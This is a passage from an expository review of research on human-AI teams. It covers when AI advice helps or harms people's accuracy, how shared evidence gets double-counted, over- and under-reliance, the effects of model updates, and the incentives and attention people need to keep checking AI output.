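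A capable model may also be better at deciding when to involve the person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person each steered a figure through the same maze. Only one figure could move per turn, and the model chose which. Three models that solved nearly every maze alone almost always moved their own figure first when its route was at least as short as the person's. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. Command R, which solved only 22% of the mazes alone, showed no such pattern. The evidence is thin because the only human players were four of the paper's authors. The models also saw a full map with both routes, so they didn't need to work out what the person knew, which is the difficult part of most real decisions.

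### Cues, overlap and trust

These experiments don't explain why a better AI helps some teams and not others. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical model in which the effect depends on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, and on how the person combines the two.

The task is a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the outset. The evidence consists of *cues*, small pieces of information that are individually unreliable but point towards the right answer on average. A doctor's cues might include a shadow on a scan and the patient's age. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may have some in common. Each adds up their own cues and answers yes or no according to the total.

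Capability, written τ, is the number of cues someone has multiplied by how informative each one is. With twice as many cues, the useful signal doubles while the random noise grows only by a factor of √2, so accuracy rises with the square root of capability:

accuracy alone = Φ(√(τ/2)).

Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its centre. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84.1%.

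Overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If a larger AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the average overlap stays the same, because it equals the share of the pool that the person has. Making a model bigger therefore doesn't by itself increase the share of its cues that are new to the person.

The person sees the AI's total and adds it to their own. Kong and colleagues use two numbers to describe how people do this. *Trust* is the factor by which the person multiplies the AI's evidence, where 1 is full trust and anything less is a discount. *Awareness* is how much of the overlap the person takes into account. Someone with no awareness treats the AI's total as if none of it were already in their own, which is complete correlation neglect.

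For a person who trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap, the team's accuracy is Φ(r), where

r = (τH + τA) / √(2(τH + τA + 2λτA)).

H stands for the human and A for the AI. The term 2λτA is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice.

### A weak AI, an equal and a stronger one

Suppose the person has 20 cues, each contributing 0.1 to capability, so τH = 2 and the person alone scores 84.1%. The person has 80% of the AI's cues (λ = 0.8). The table compares three AIs. The last column is for a perfect Bayesian, who knows the overlap and weighs the two totals as probability theory requires.

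| AI's cues | Shared with the person | AI alone | Team that ignores overlap | Perfect Bayesian with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 69.1% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| 20 | 16 | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 25 | 20 | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.8% |

The weakest AI makes the person slightly worse, the second one produces synergy, and the third does better without the person.

Adding the weakest AI's total to the person's own does harm because the AI has only one new cue, and the sum doubles the weight of four arbitrary cues that they share. The combined total counts 16 cues once, the 4 shared cues twice and the new one once. The signal grows from 20 units to 25, an increase of 25%. But noise depends on the squares of the weights, which add up to 16 + 4 × 4 + 1 = 33 instead of 20, so the noise grows by a factor of √(33/20), or about 28%.

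The person has four cues that the second AI lacks, which is enough to outweigh the double counting. The third AI has all 20 of the person's cues and five others. The person has nothing to add, so any influence they have on the answer can only make it worse.

For this person and this overlap, the team is the most accurate option only when the AI alone scores between about 78.1% and 86.0%. Below that range the person alone is most accurate, and above it the AI alone is. Kong and colleagues call the three regions impairment, complementarity and automation. As overlap rises, the complementarity region shrinks from both sides, and at complete overlap it is a single point where all three options are equally accurate. When overlap is 50% or less, seeing the AI's answer never lowers a fully trusting person's accuracy.

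The formula also implies that making the AI more capable can make the team less accurate, though in this example the effect is small. As the AI's accuracy rises from chance to about 68%, the team's accuracy falls from 84.1% to 83.5%. Beyond that point, every improvement in the AI makes the team more accurate. At the top of the range, however, the AI alone improves faster than the team, so the team does worse relative to it.

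### Why a perfect Bayesian never loses

Seeing the AI's answer can't make a perfect Bayesian less accurate on average. Such a person could ignore the AI and still score 84.1%, or copy it and match its score, so the best way of combining the two opinions must be at least as accurate as either. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, expresses the benefit of AI assistance as the value of the information the AI adds minus the loss from using it badly. The value is never negative, and the loss is zero for a perfect Bayesian.

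The argument assumes that the person knows how the AI's evidence relates to their own, but people don't know this. With the weakest AI in the table, a Bayesian would give the AI's total a quarter of the weight of their own. With the second, the Bayesian would weight the two totals equally, which is why adding them happens to be exactly right. With the third, the Bayesian would ignore their own total and copy the AI. People can hardly choose these weights without knowing how many cues they share with the AI, and they can't learn that from the AI's answer alone.

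Even a perfect Bayesian sees only the AI's total in this model, so an AI that listed its reasons could help. If the person could cross out the individual cues they already had, the first two teams would reach 84.7% and 86.3%. But that takes careful checking, and explanations usually fail to produce synergy, which suggests that people seldom do it.

Low trust can make up for ignoring the overlap. Someone who counted shared cues twice but discounted the weakest AI by three quarters would end up with the Bayesian's rule and score 84.3%. With the strongest AI, the same habit would lower the team's accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. So the right amount of scepticism to teach people depends on the model.

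Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people keep using it the same way, the AI alone eventually becomes the best option. In the model, this holds whenever there is some overlap and it stays fixed. But overlap can't stay high as the AI improves. An AI that scores 95% alone would have about 54 cues, and the person in the example has only 20, so they can share at most 37% of the AI's cues. People can still contribute alongside an AI this strong if they have cues it lacks. If the AI has all 20 of the person's cues, a fully trusting person who ignores the overlap lowers the team's accuracy to about 94%. If it has none of them, the same person raises it to about 97%.

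### The fit to ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated their model from the ChatBench data. They used only people who had first answered on their own, and only conversations in which the chatbot committed to one of the options, which left 2,199 answers from 315 people. These people were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with a chatbot. People with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, less than the 88.4% that GPT-4o's own answers in the conversations would have scored. People with Llama scored 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama's answers, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. In Kong and colleagues' model, GPT-4o is in the automation region and Llama is on its border.

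To estimate trust, Kong and colleagues measured the evidence from the person and from the AI. For the person, they used stated confidence. People who said they were very confident were right 79% of the time, and those who said they weren't confident were right 29% of the time. For the AI, they used the share of its 50 solo attempts at the same question that were right. They then worked out how strongly people's final answers depended on each measure. People gave the AI's evidence 28.5% of the weight a Bayesian would have given it.

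Kong and colleagues also simulated better-calibrated trust. Whenever the person and the AI disagreed, a statistical rule picked the answer more likely to be right, given the person's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real people. This raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, just below GPT-4o's accuracy on its own. With Llama, the rule's accuracy was 1.4 points lower than real people's. They think this is because people could notice when Llama's reasoning was poor, whereas the rule didn't take the reasoning into account.

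The figure of a quarter probably makes people look more stubborn than they were. On about 62% of the answers, the model had been right in all 50 solo attempts or wrong in all 50, and the calculation treats that as near-certain evidence. Participants never saw those attempts. Someone chatting with GPT-4o sees a single answer, usually in the same confident tone however often the model had been right, so part of the apparent low trust is missing information. The figure also ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the calculation caps these extreme cases, but it stays far below 1.

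The estimate also covers only one of the two steps at which people lost accuracy. Kong and colleagues dropped conversations without a definite answer, about a quarter of the total, which removed many failures of the kind that Chang and colleagues found most often with GPT-4o. This probably explains much of why the shortfall is only 3 points here but about 10 in Chang's comparison, although the mix of questions also differs. If so, helping people ask the full question could improve accuracy more than persuading them to trust the answer.

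ChatBench is a poor place to look for double counting, because Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates put overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero for the moral scenarios. At these levels, the model predicts that ignoring overlap does no harm. If Llama did make people worse on the moral scenarios, something other than double counting must have caused it.

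With so little overlap, it is also hard to tell from the data whether people notice it. One method gave an awareness estimate of 0.32 and another gave 1, the maximum. Kong and colleagues can reject complete correlation neglect, but little else. An alternative method also gave far higher estimates of overlap, 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, which reversed the order of the two AIs.

Kong and colleagues call their linear rule, in which people add up two weighted totals, a substantial simplification. It leaves out people who follow the AI on some topics and disregard it on others. The regions may well be right for stronger models too, but the weight of a quarter describes how a group of online workers treated GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, which are far behind today's models.

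### Radiologists who saw the same X-ray as the AI

A fairer test of double counting has the person and the AI look at the same evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 227 professional radiologists, who judged how likely it was that past patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists saw an X-ray either on its own, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI was an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and it didn't use the histories. Some radiologists read the same patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.

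Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

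The participants' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Compared with working without the AI, they were more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two biases together fitted this behaviour best. The first is *automation neglect*, giving the AI's prediction too little weight relative to one's own information. (Giving it too much is automation bias.) The second is *signal dependence neglect*, ignoring that one's own opinion and the AI's come partly from the same X-ray. Correlation neglect is an example.

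Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone can't make an AI harmful, because a radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Signal dependence neglect can do harm, because the radiologist treats the AI's restatement of what the X-ray shows as a second opinion. A confident prediction usually adds enough new information to outweigh this harm, but an uncertain one adds little, so the harm can easily exceed the benefit.

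The experiment used only one AI, but that AI was a strong partner on some patients and a weak one on others, so in a sense the experiment still compared the two. A better model would presumably make confident, correct predictions for more patients, and so help radiologists more often. It would also be more accurate alone, so the team wouldn't necessarily achieve synergy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given the biases they measured, most cases should go to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help.

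People in other jobs may give an AI too little weight for different reasons. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring discusses a related experiment with fact-checkers. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have alone, and they sometimes overruled it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. The radiologists valued their own information about right but undervalued the AI's. Telling radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but fact-checkers would need to learn how often they themselves are wrong.

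Moehring also suggests training AI systems on what people tend to miss. Such a system might score worse alone, but Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's view that the best-performing model isn't necessarily the best one for people to use. By Kong and colleagues' formula, an AI with only 10 cues, two of which the person with 20 cues already has, scores 76.0% alone, well below the person, but the two together score 87.5%. That is more than the same person achieves with any of the three AIs in the earlier table, including the one that scores 86.8% alone and would rank higher on a benchmark that tests models by themselves.

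### When an update makes the team worse

In all these comparisons, each person used a single model. Over weeks or months with one AI, people learn where it tends to make mistakes, and an update can make that knowledge useless. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases, all of a type that the user recognises and can solve alone. The user overrules it on those, accepts everything else, and gets all 100 right. An update then reduces the AI's errors to 15. If all 15 are among the original 20, the team still gets everything right. If they are all new, the user accepts them all, and the team's score drops from 100 to 85 even though the AI's own score has risen from 80 to 85.

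Bansal, Nushi and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects a team's performance in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). People made 150 decisions with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time until an update halfway through raised its accuracy to 85%. Team performance improved when the update was *compatible*, meaning that it added no errors where the old version had been right. When the update did introduce new errors, teams performed worse than those that had kept the old AI.

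The damage didn't keep growing, and performance settled again as people got used to the new version. How much an update harms the team's performance therefore depends on how quickly users can find the new version's errors and how soon the next update comes. People must also be able to recognise the new kinds of error. If an AI's mistakes follow no visible pattern, users have learned nothing about them that an update could make outdated.

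Bansal and colleagues found that retraining a system on more data made it more accurate, but its compatibility with the previous version could be surprisingly low. They proposed an extra training penalty for each mistake the previous version didn't make. Developers can increase the penalty to make an update more compatible, but this usually makes it less accurate. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, since a new error disrupts only people who would have come across the case and relied on the old answer.

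## Over-reliance and under-reliance

After an update, people may accept new errors that they have no reason to suspect. The harm depends on how often they accept a wrong answer and on how many wrong answers the AI gives. As models improve, people can become more likely to accept a wrong answer even though the AI gives fewer of them.

### Rates and error counts

The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that they reject:

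over-reliance rate = P(person follows the AI | the AI is wrong)

under-reliance rate = P(person rejects the AI | the AI is right).

The vertical bar means "given that". When people answer before they see the advice, researchers often count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first, because the AI didn't mislead someone who would have made the same mistake anyway. In the 100-case example, the person gave up 3 of the 6 answers that only they had right, so the over-reliance rate is 50% by this count. If the rate covers all 10 of the AI's errors, it is 70%, because the final answer matched the AI's on those 3 and on the 4 where the person had already made the same mistake. The under-reliance rate is 25% if it covers the 16 cases where only the AI was right, and about 4% if it covers all 90 of the AI's right answers.

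Trust is a belief or feeling that the AI is dependable, while reliance is what the person does with its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by comparing people's answers with the AI's.

Neither rate gives the number of errors that result. Suppose an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 cases and a person accepts half of its wrong answers, so 10 errors get through. A better AI is wrong on only 4, and the person, who now rarely sees a mistake, accepts 90% of them. The over-reliance rate has nearly doubled, but only 3.6 errors get through on average. Because the new AI makes only 4 errors, more can get through than before only if the person accepted less than a fifth of the old AI's errors. For example, someone who accepted 10% of the old AI's errors let 2 through, and would let through 3.6 if they accepted 90% of the new AI's.

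Under-reliance also adds errors, because rejecting a right answer to a yes-or-no question always means giving a wrong one. If the person rejects 10% of the first AI's right answers and 2% of the second's, that adds 8 errors with the first and 1.9 with the second, and the team's total falls from 18 to about 5.5. Anyone affected by the decisions should prefer the second team. But the first AI alone would have made 20 errors and the second 4, so on balance the person prevents two errors when working with the first AI and adds about one and a half when working with the second.

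### Following an AI one cannot check

Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a person who can't judge its answers at all follows every one. By the definition above, the person's over-reliance rate is 100%.

There is a good argument that the person is behaving sensibly. They can't tell which answers are wrong, so any answer they reject has a 95% chance of being right. If they rejected a random 5% of the answers, to match the AI's error rate, they would be right only 90.5% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Most people follow their pharmacist's advice for the same reason. If the person has no way to be more accurate, an over-reliance rate of 100% reflects their lack of knowledge and is weak evidence of how well they make decisions.

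This argument assumes that all errors are equally costly. Suppose 5% of the boilers that an AI classifies as safe are faulty, and an engineer's visit costs $100. Sending an engineer every time costs $100 per boiler, while trusting the AI costs, on average, 5% of the cost of a missed fault. If a missed fault costs more than $2,000, always following the AI is more expensive, even though the person can't tell which boilers are dangerous.

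An AI with an average accuracy of 95% can also be wrong on most unusual cases. For example, it could be right on 99% of ordinary cases but only 19% of the unusual cases that make up the other 5%. Someone who can't judge the answers might still notice that a case is unusual and ask for help. However, IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes research suggesting that AI influences people more in rare circumstances, where it is also more likely to be wrong.

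A person who always follows the AI also provides no check on it. If a hospital requires a doctor to sign each of an AI's reports and the doctor approves everything, the signature adds no safety, and nobody will notice if the AI's accuracy drops from 95% to 80%. Deferring to an AI on moral questions may also do harm, even when its advice is good. Landes (2026) argues that people can grow morally when an AI's reasons convince them, but that simply deferring to it can prevent or even reverse that growth.

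The fairest way to judge a person who follows the AI is to compare their decision with the best one they could have made with what they knew. By that standard, following the AI is reasonable when its errors do little harm, and a mistake when the person ignores a second opinion they could easily get or clear signs that the case is unusual. In both situations the AI's errors go uncaught, which is a problem for an organisation that relies on this person to catch them.

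### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Most people who use an AI know something about the subject. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players, who formed nine teams and competed in 24 games alongside 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Each team chose two agents for each game. On the "bonus" questions, the players agreed on their own answer, then saw each agent's answer, stated confidence and explanation before giving a final answer.

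The players' first answers were right 42.6% of the time, a randomly chosen agent was right 59.2% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.4% of the time. The players or at least one of their agents had the right answer at the start on 80.5% of questions. The final accuracy was slightly higher because teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had proposed. Such strong synergy is unusual, and the questions probably helped, because their writers had deliberately made them hard for people and for AI in different ways, which reduces shared mistakes.

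Gor and colleagues report that players missed 3.7% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with an agent's right one, and gave up 1.5% of their right first answers for an agent's wrong one. But the agents agreed with many of those right first answers, so in those cases players had no wrong advice to follow. The paper also reports that teams rejected misleading AI answers 88% of the time, which implies an over-reliance rate of about 12% when the advice was wrong.

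Under-reliance rose to 60.7% when one agent gave the same wrong answer as the players and the other gave the right one. Over-reliance also rose, to more than 10%, when the players started with the right answer but both agents gave the same wrong one.

Gor and colleagues attribute the 60.7% to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They may be right, but the players could also have been following the majority, since a player and one agent who agree against the other agent make up two opinions out of three. Whether following the majority is a mistake depends on how often it is right in such splits, and the 60.7% covers only splits where it was wrong. Correlation neglect, which means treating related opinions as independent, may also have contributed, because several agents used the same underlying models, and people and models may be drawn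 to the same wrong answers.

Players relied on agreement between the agents when they made both kinds of error. An observer who watched recordings of the games judged that agreement was the main reason for 54.8% of the decisions to revise an answer, and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Agreement is a useful cue, but it can lead people to keep a wrong answer or abandon a right one, depending on who is mistaken. Players also tended to choose explanations that included quotations or repeated words from the question, although a good understanding of the question was a better sign that an explanation's answer was right.

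### How closely reliance follows accuracy

The trivia players also had to decide when to let an agent act without seeing its answer first. On the "tossup" questions, any player or agent could buzz in, and the team lost points for a wrong answer given too early. Players could mute an agent that they considered unreliable, which helped eight of the nine teams. However, 73% of the mutings came later than the best moment in hindsight, and 18% came earlier, by an average of almost 10 questions in a 20-question game. These figures overstate the players' mistakes, because nobody could have reliably found the best moment during play, but they still show both over-reliance and under-reliance on agents.

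*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliance in money. In the study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. People do best in this kind of auction by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

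The last column below shows what the chance would be worth, on average, if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The bids rose by only 6 cents as the value rose by 20, so participants undervalued the most accurate tool the most. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so, or disliked the gamble. Either would lower all three bids, but neither easily explains why the bids were so close together. Ten attempts are also weak evidence, so a sensible person would partly keep their initial opinion of AI.

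If people adjust this slowly in general, better models will bring more under-reliance until users catch up. ChatBench participants gave their chatbots' answers little weight, which is consistent with this, although they had much less evidence of how accurate the chatbots were.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Easy failures did significantly lower people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be. They may have changed people's attitudes more than their behaviour, but one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that the two effects differ.

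### Distrust and influence

People can dislike AI and still do what it recommends. *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"; Antipov, 2026) describes three investment experiments that the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes of City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 people. At the start, most participants said they would rather get financial advice from a person than from an AI. Participants then decided how much to invest, with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly chosen human or AI adviser, and could change the amount.

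The AI's advice influenced participants about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but the AI's advice influenced them no less than it influenced others.

An earlier poster, Musso and Kappes's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), gives more detail on two experiments of this type, with 138 and 578 participants. It measures influence by the weight of advice:

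weight of advice = (final amount − first amount) / (recommended amount − first amount).

In the first experiment, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.43, equivalent to planning to invest $100, receiving a recommendation of $200 and settling on $143. The average preference for human advisers was mild, at 57 on a scale where 50 is indifference and 100 is a strong preference for a human. However, participants with strong preferences followed their preferred kind of adviser more, so the finding that dislike of AI doesn't reduce its influence may not hold for the people who dislike it most.

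The 2026 experiments also didn't test how good the AI's advice was, so they can't show over-reliance. Whether a weight of 0.43 is too high or too low depends on the quality of the advice.

Other researchers have found similar gaps between preference and behaviour. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that in geopolitical forecasting, people's preference for one kind of adviser didn't predict whether or how they used its advice. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more, but most chose the professional when they could pick.

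People can also trust AI advisers more than human ones without being more influenced by them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no adviser. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions were about the same in all three groups. Even having an adviser made no detectable difference, so the experiment had little chance of showing that trust affects decisions.

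Some evidence suggests that attitudes do matter when the advice is wrong. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI decision aids aren't neutral* (2026) summarises a study in which people with a positive view of AI seemed more likely to be misled by it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the investment experiments. Sceptics could give AI advice as much weight on average as enthusiasts do and still be better at spotting bad advice, but none of these studies tested that.

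Distrust may offer so little protection partly because people don't bother to argue with a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less, apparently because they assumed it couldn't change its mind, and it persuaded them more. These questions have no right answer, so nobody was over-relying, but people who don't argue with an AI about matters of opinion may not challenge its factual claims either.

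### Why reducing one error often increases the other

The same person can make both errors while judging every answer by the same standard. A simple model from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, shows why. Suppose a person gives each of the AI's answers a plausibility score and accepts those above some cut-off. The scores of wrong answers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of right answers follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. These curves overlap so much that, with almost any cut-off, the person will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

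The table shows what happens on 100 yes-or-no cases as the person becomes more willing to accept the AI's answers.

| Cut-off | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Team errors, AI right on 80 | Team errors, AI right on 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strict) | 16% | 50% | 43.2 | 48.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| −1 (lenient) | 84% | 2% | 18.6 | 5.5 |
| None (accept everything) | 100% | 0% | 20 | 4 |

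Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. With the weaker AI, the lenient person is slightly more accurate than the AI alone, despite accepting 84% of its errors. With the stronger AI, the best cut-off is so low that the person would accept 99.6% of the AI's errors, and the gain over accepting everything would be negligible. Even someone who used the advice as well as they could would therefore have a higher over-reliance rate with the better AI, so a rising rate does not by itself show that people are getting lazier.

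The model assumes that the stronger AI's remaining errors are as easy to spot as the weaker one's. They could well be harder, which would make checking even less useful. The model also treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, the best cut-off is higher.

Making all of the AI's answers look more plausible, whether right or wrong, has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found that displaying a model's reasoning does this. In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers and predicted which candidates would get the job. They gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then gave a final answer. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings of education and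 experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

Some participants saw none of the AI's reasoning, some saw a brief version and some a long one.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, extra information | Accuracy gain from the extra information |
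|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people who had the same information, but less accurate than people who also had the personality rating. In the first phase, people had the same information as the AI, so agreeing with it more often made them slightly more accurate. In the second phase, they also had the rating, and agreeing more often meant making less use of it. People still used the rating and agreed with the AI less than before, but agreement fell less among those who saw the AI's reasoning. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

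The loss is probably smaller than the last column suggests, because that column shows improvement from the first phase to the second, and people who saw the reasoning started with slightly higher accuracy, so they had less to gain. Chen and colleagues also describe agreement as trust, but agreement measures behaviour, and it includes cases where the AI was right as well as cases where it was wrong. The experiment still shows how the same change in behaviour can help when the AI is the better judge and hurt when the person is.

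Similarly, in an experiment on savings plans in which 3,700 participants made fictional investments, AI advisers influenced people more than human advisers did, whether the advice was good or bad (University of Bayreuth, 2026). The AI's greater influence would have reduced under-reliance on the good advice and increased over-reliance on the bad. Telling participants that a chatbot belonged to a bank that could profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence.

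Both errors can fall together if people get better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In the model, a person with a cut-off halfway between the two curves makes each error 31% of the time. If the curves were twice as far apart, each error rate would drop to 16%.

The trivia players seem to have made this kind of progress. When their two agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time early on and 88% later. They also adopted more of the right answers available. These figures come from only nine teams, though, and the strongest teams still tended to under-rely while the weakest tended to over-rely. The players had plenty of chances to learn, because their agents were often wrong and they soon found out. Someone whose AI is wrong in 4% of cases would need five times as many cases to see the same number of mistakes as someone whose AI is wrong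 in 20%.

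## Effort and unaided skill when the AI is usually right

When an AI is rarely wrong, most checks find no errors, so people may check less. If they do little of the work themselves for long enough, they may also get worse at it.

### When checking pays

For someone who bears all the costs, checking an AI's answer is worthwhile only if

AI's error rate × chance of catching an error × cost of an error > cost of checking.

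Suppose an AI prepares invoices for a shop owner. Checking one takes the owner four minutes, worth $2, and catches 80% of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Checks per error caught | Cost of an error at which checking breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | $25 |
| 1% | 125 | $250 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | $2,500 |

With the least accurate AI, the owner catches an error after about 50 minutes of checking, but with the most accurate, it takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks.

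A small improvement in the AI can make the finished work less accurate if it leads people to stop checking. Suppose a wrong invoice costs $250. If the AI is wrong on 1.1% of invoices, checking pays, and 0.22% go out wrong. If an update cuts the AI's error rate to 0.9%, checking no longer pays, and 0.9% go out wrong, about four times as many as before. The owner still saves money, because the average combined cost of errors and checking falls from $2.55 to $2.25 per invoice.

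*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar jump in a more general model. In one version, a person makes full effort until the AI's reliability reaches (β − γ)/β, where β is how much a unit of effort can add to output and γ is the burden of that unit on the person. If the burden is a tenth of what the effort can add, the person cuts back sharply once the AI is 90% reliable, and productivity falls.

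### Paying someone else to check

Suppose the owner hires a clerk to check the invoices but still pays for any errors. The owner can't see how carefully the clerk checks, so the clerk gets a reward for every invoice that turns out to be right. Checking raises the chance of a reward only by the error rate times the catch rate, so to make checking worthwhile the reward must be at least $25, $250 or $2,500, the same figures as in the table. Almost all the invoices would have been right without checking, so the clerk collects the reward on almost every one, and with the most accurate AI the owner pays about $2,500 per invoice for four minutes' work.

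Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In a summary of their research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational manager might respond: delay adopting a better AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Under any rule that depends only on right answers, including a bonus for a perfect month, the pay needed for a worker who doesn't mind risk still grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). This second bound is much weaker, since 1/p grows a hundredfold as the error rate falls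 from 10% to 0.1%, while log(1/p) only triples. The theorem doesn't show whether any practical rule gets close to the log(1/p) bound.

The proof also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the owner could fine the clerk $2,500 for each wrong invoice, a clerk who never checked would pay an average of $2.50 per invoice in fines, and one who checked would pay 50 cents. The $2 difference would just make up for the effort of checking, and a modest wage could offset the remaining fines. Few clerks would accept this, but a doctor who can lose a licence over a missed diagnosis already works under similar terms.

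The owner could also pay the clerk only for correcting actual AI errors. A bounty of $2,500 per corrected invoice would cost an average of $2 per invoice, and if errors were rarer, a proportionally larger bounty would keep that average the same. The theorem doesn't cover this scheme because the owner has to know when the AI was wrong, not just whether the final invoice was right. The clerk would wait about two weeks between bounties, on average, and might want extra pay for the uncertainty.

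Where an AI makes errors matters as well as how many it makes. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of invoices, but all its errors are on foreign orders, which make up 5% of the total. That means it is wrong on 20% of foreign orders, so checking them saves money if an error costs more than $12.50, and the clerk doesn't need to check the rest.

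### Attention to rare errors

Better pay may not be enough, because people find it hard to stay alert for something that seldom happens. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine in case it fails. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitoring a simulated aircraft system missed more failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. This *complacency* appeared only when people had other tasks to do at the same time. They may have been putting their attention where they expected it to be useful.

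People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This *prevalence effect* occurs partly because people want stronger evidence before they report something unusual. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, warn that the same bias affects people who label data for AI systems, so the next system may learn from their misses.

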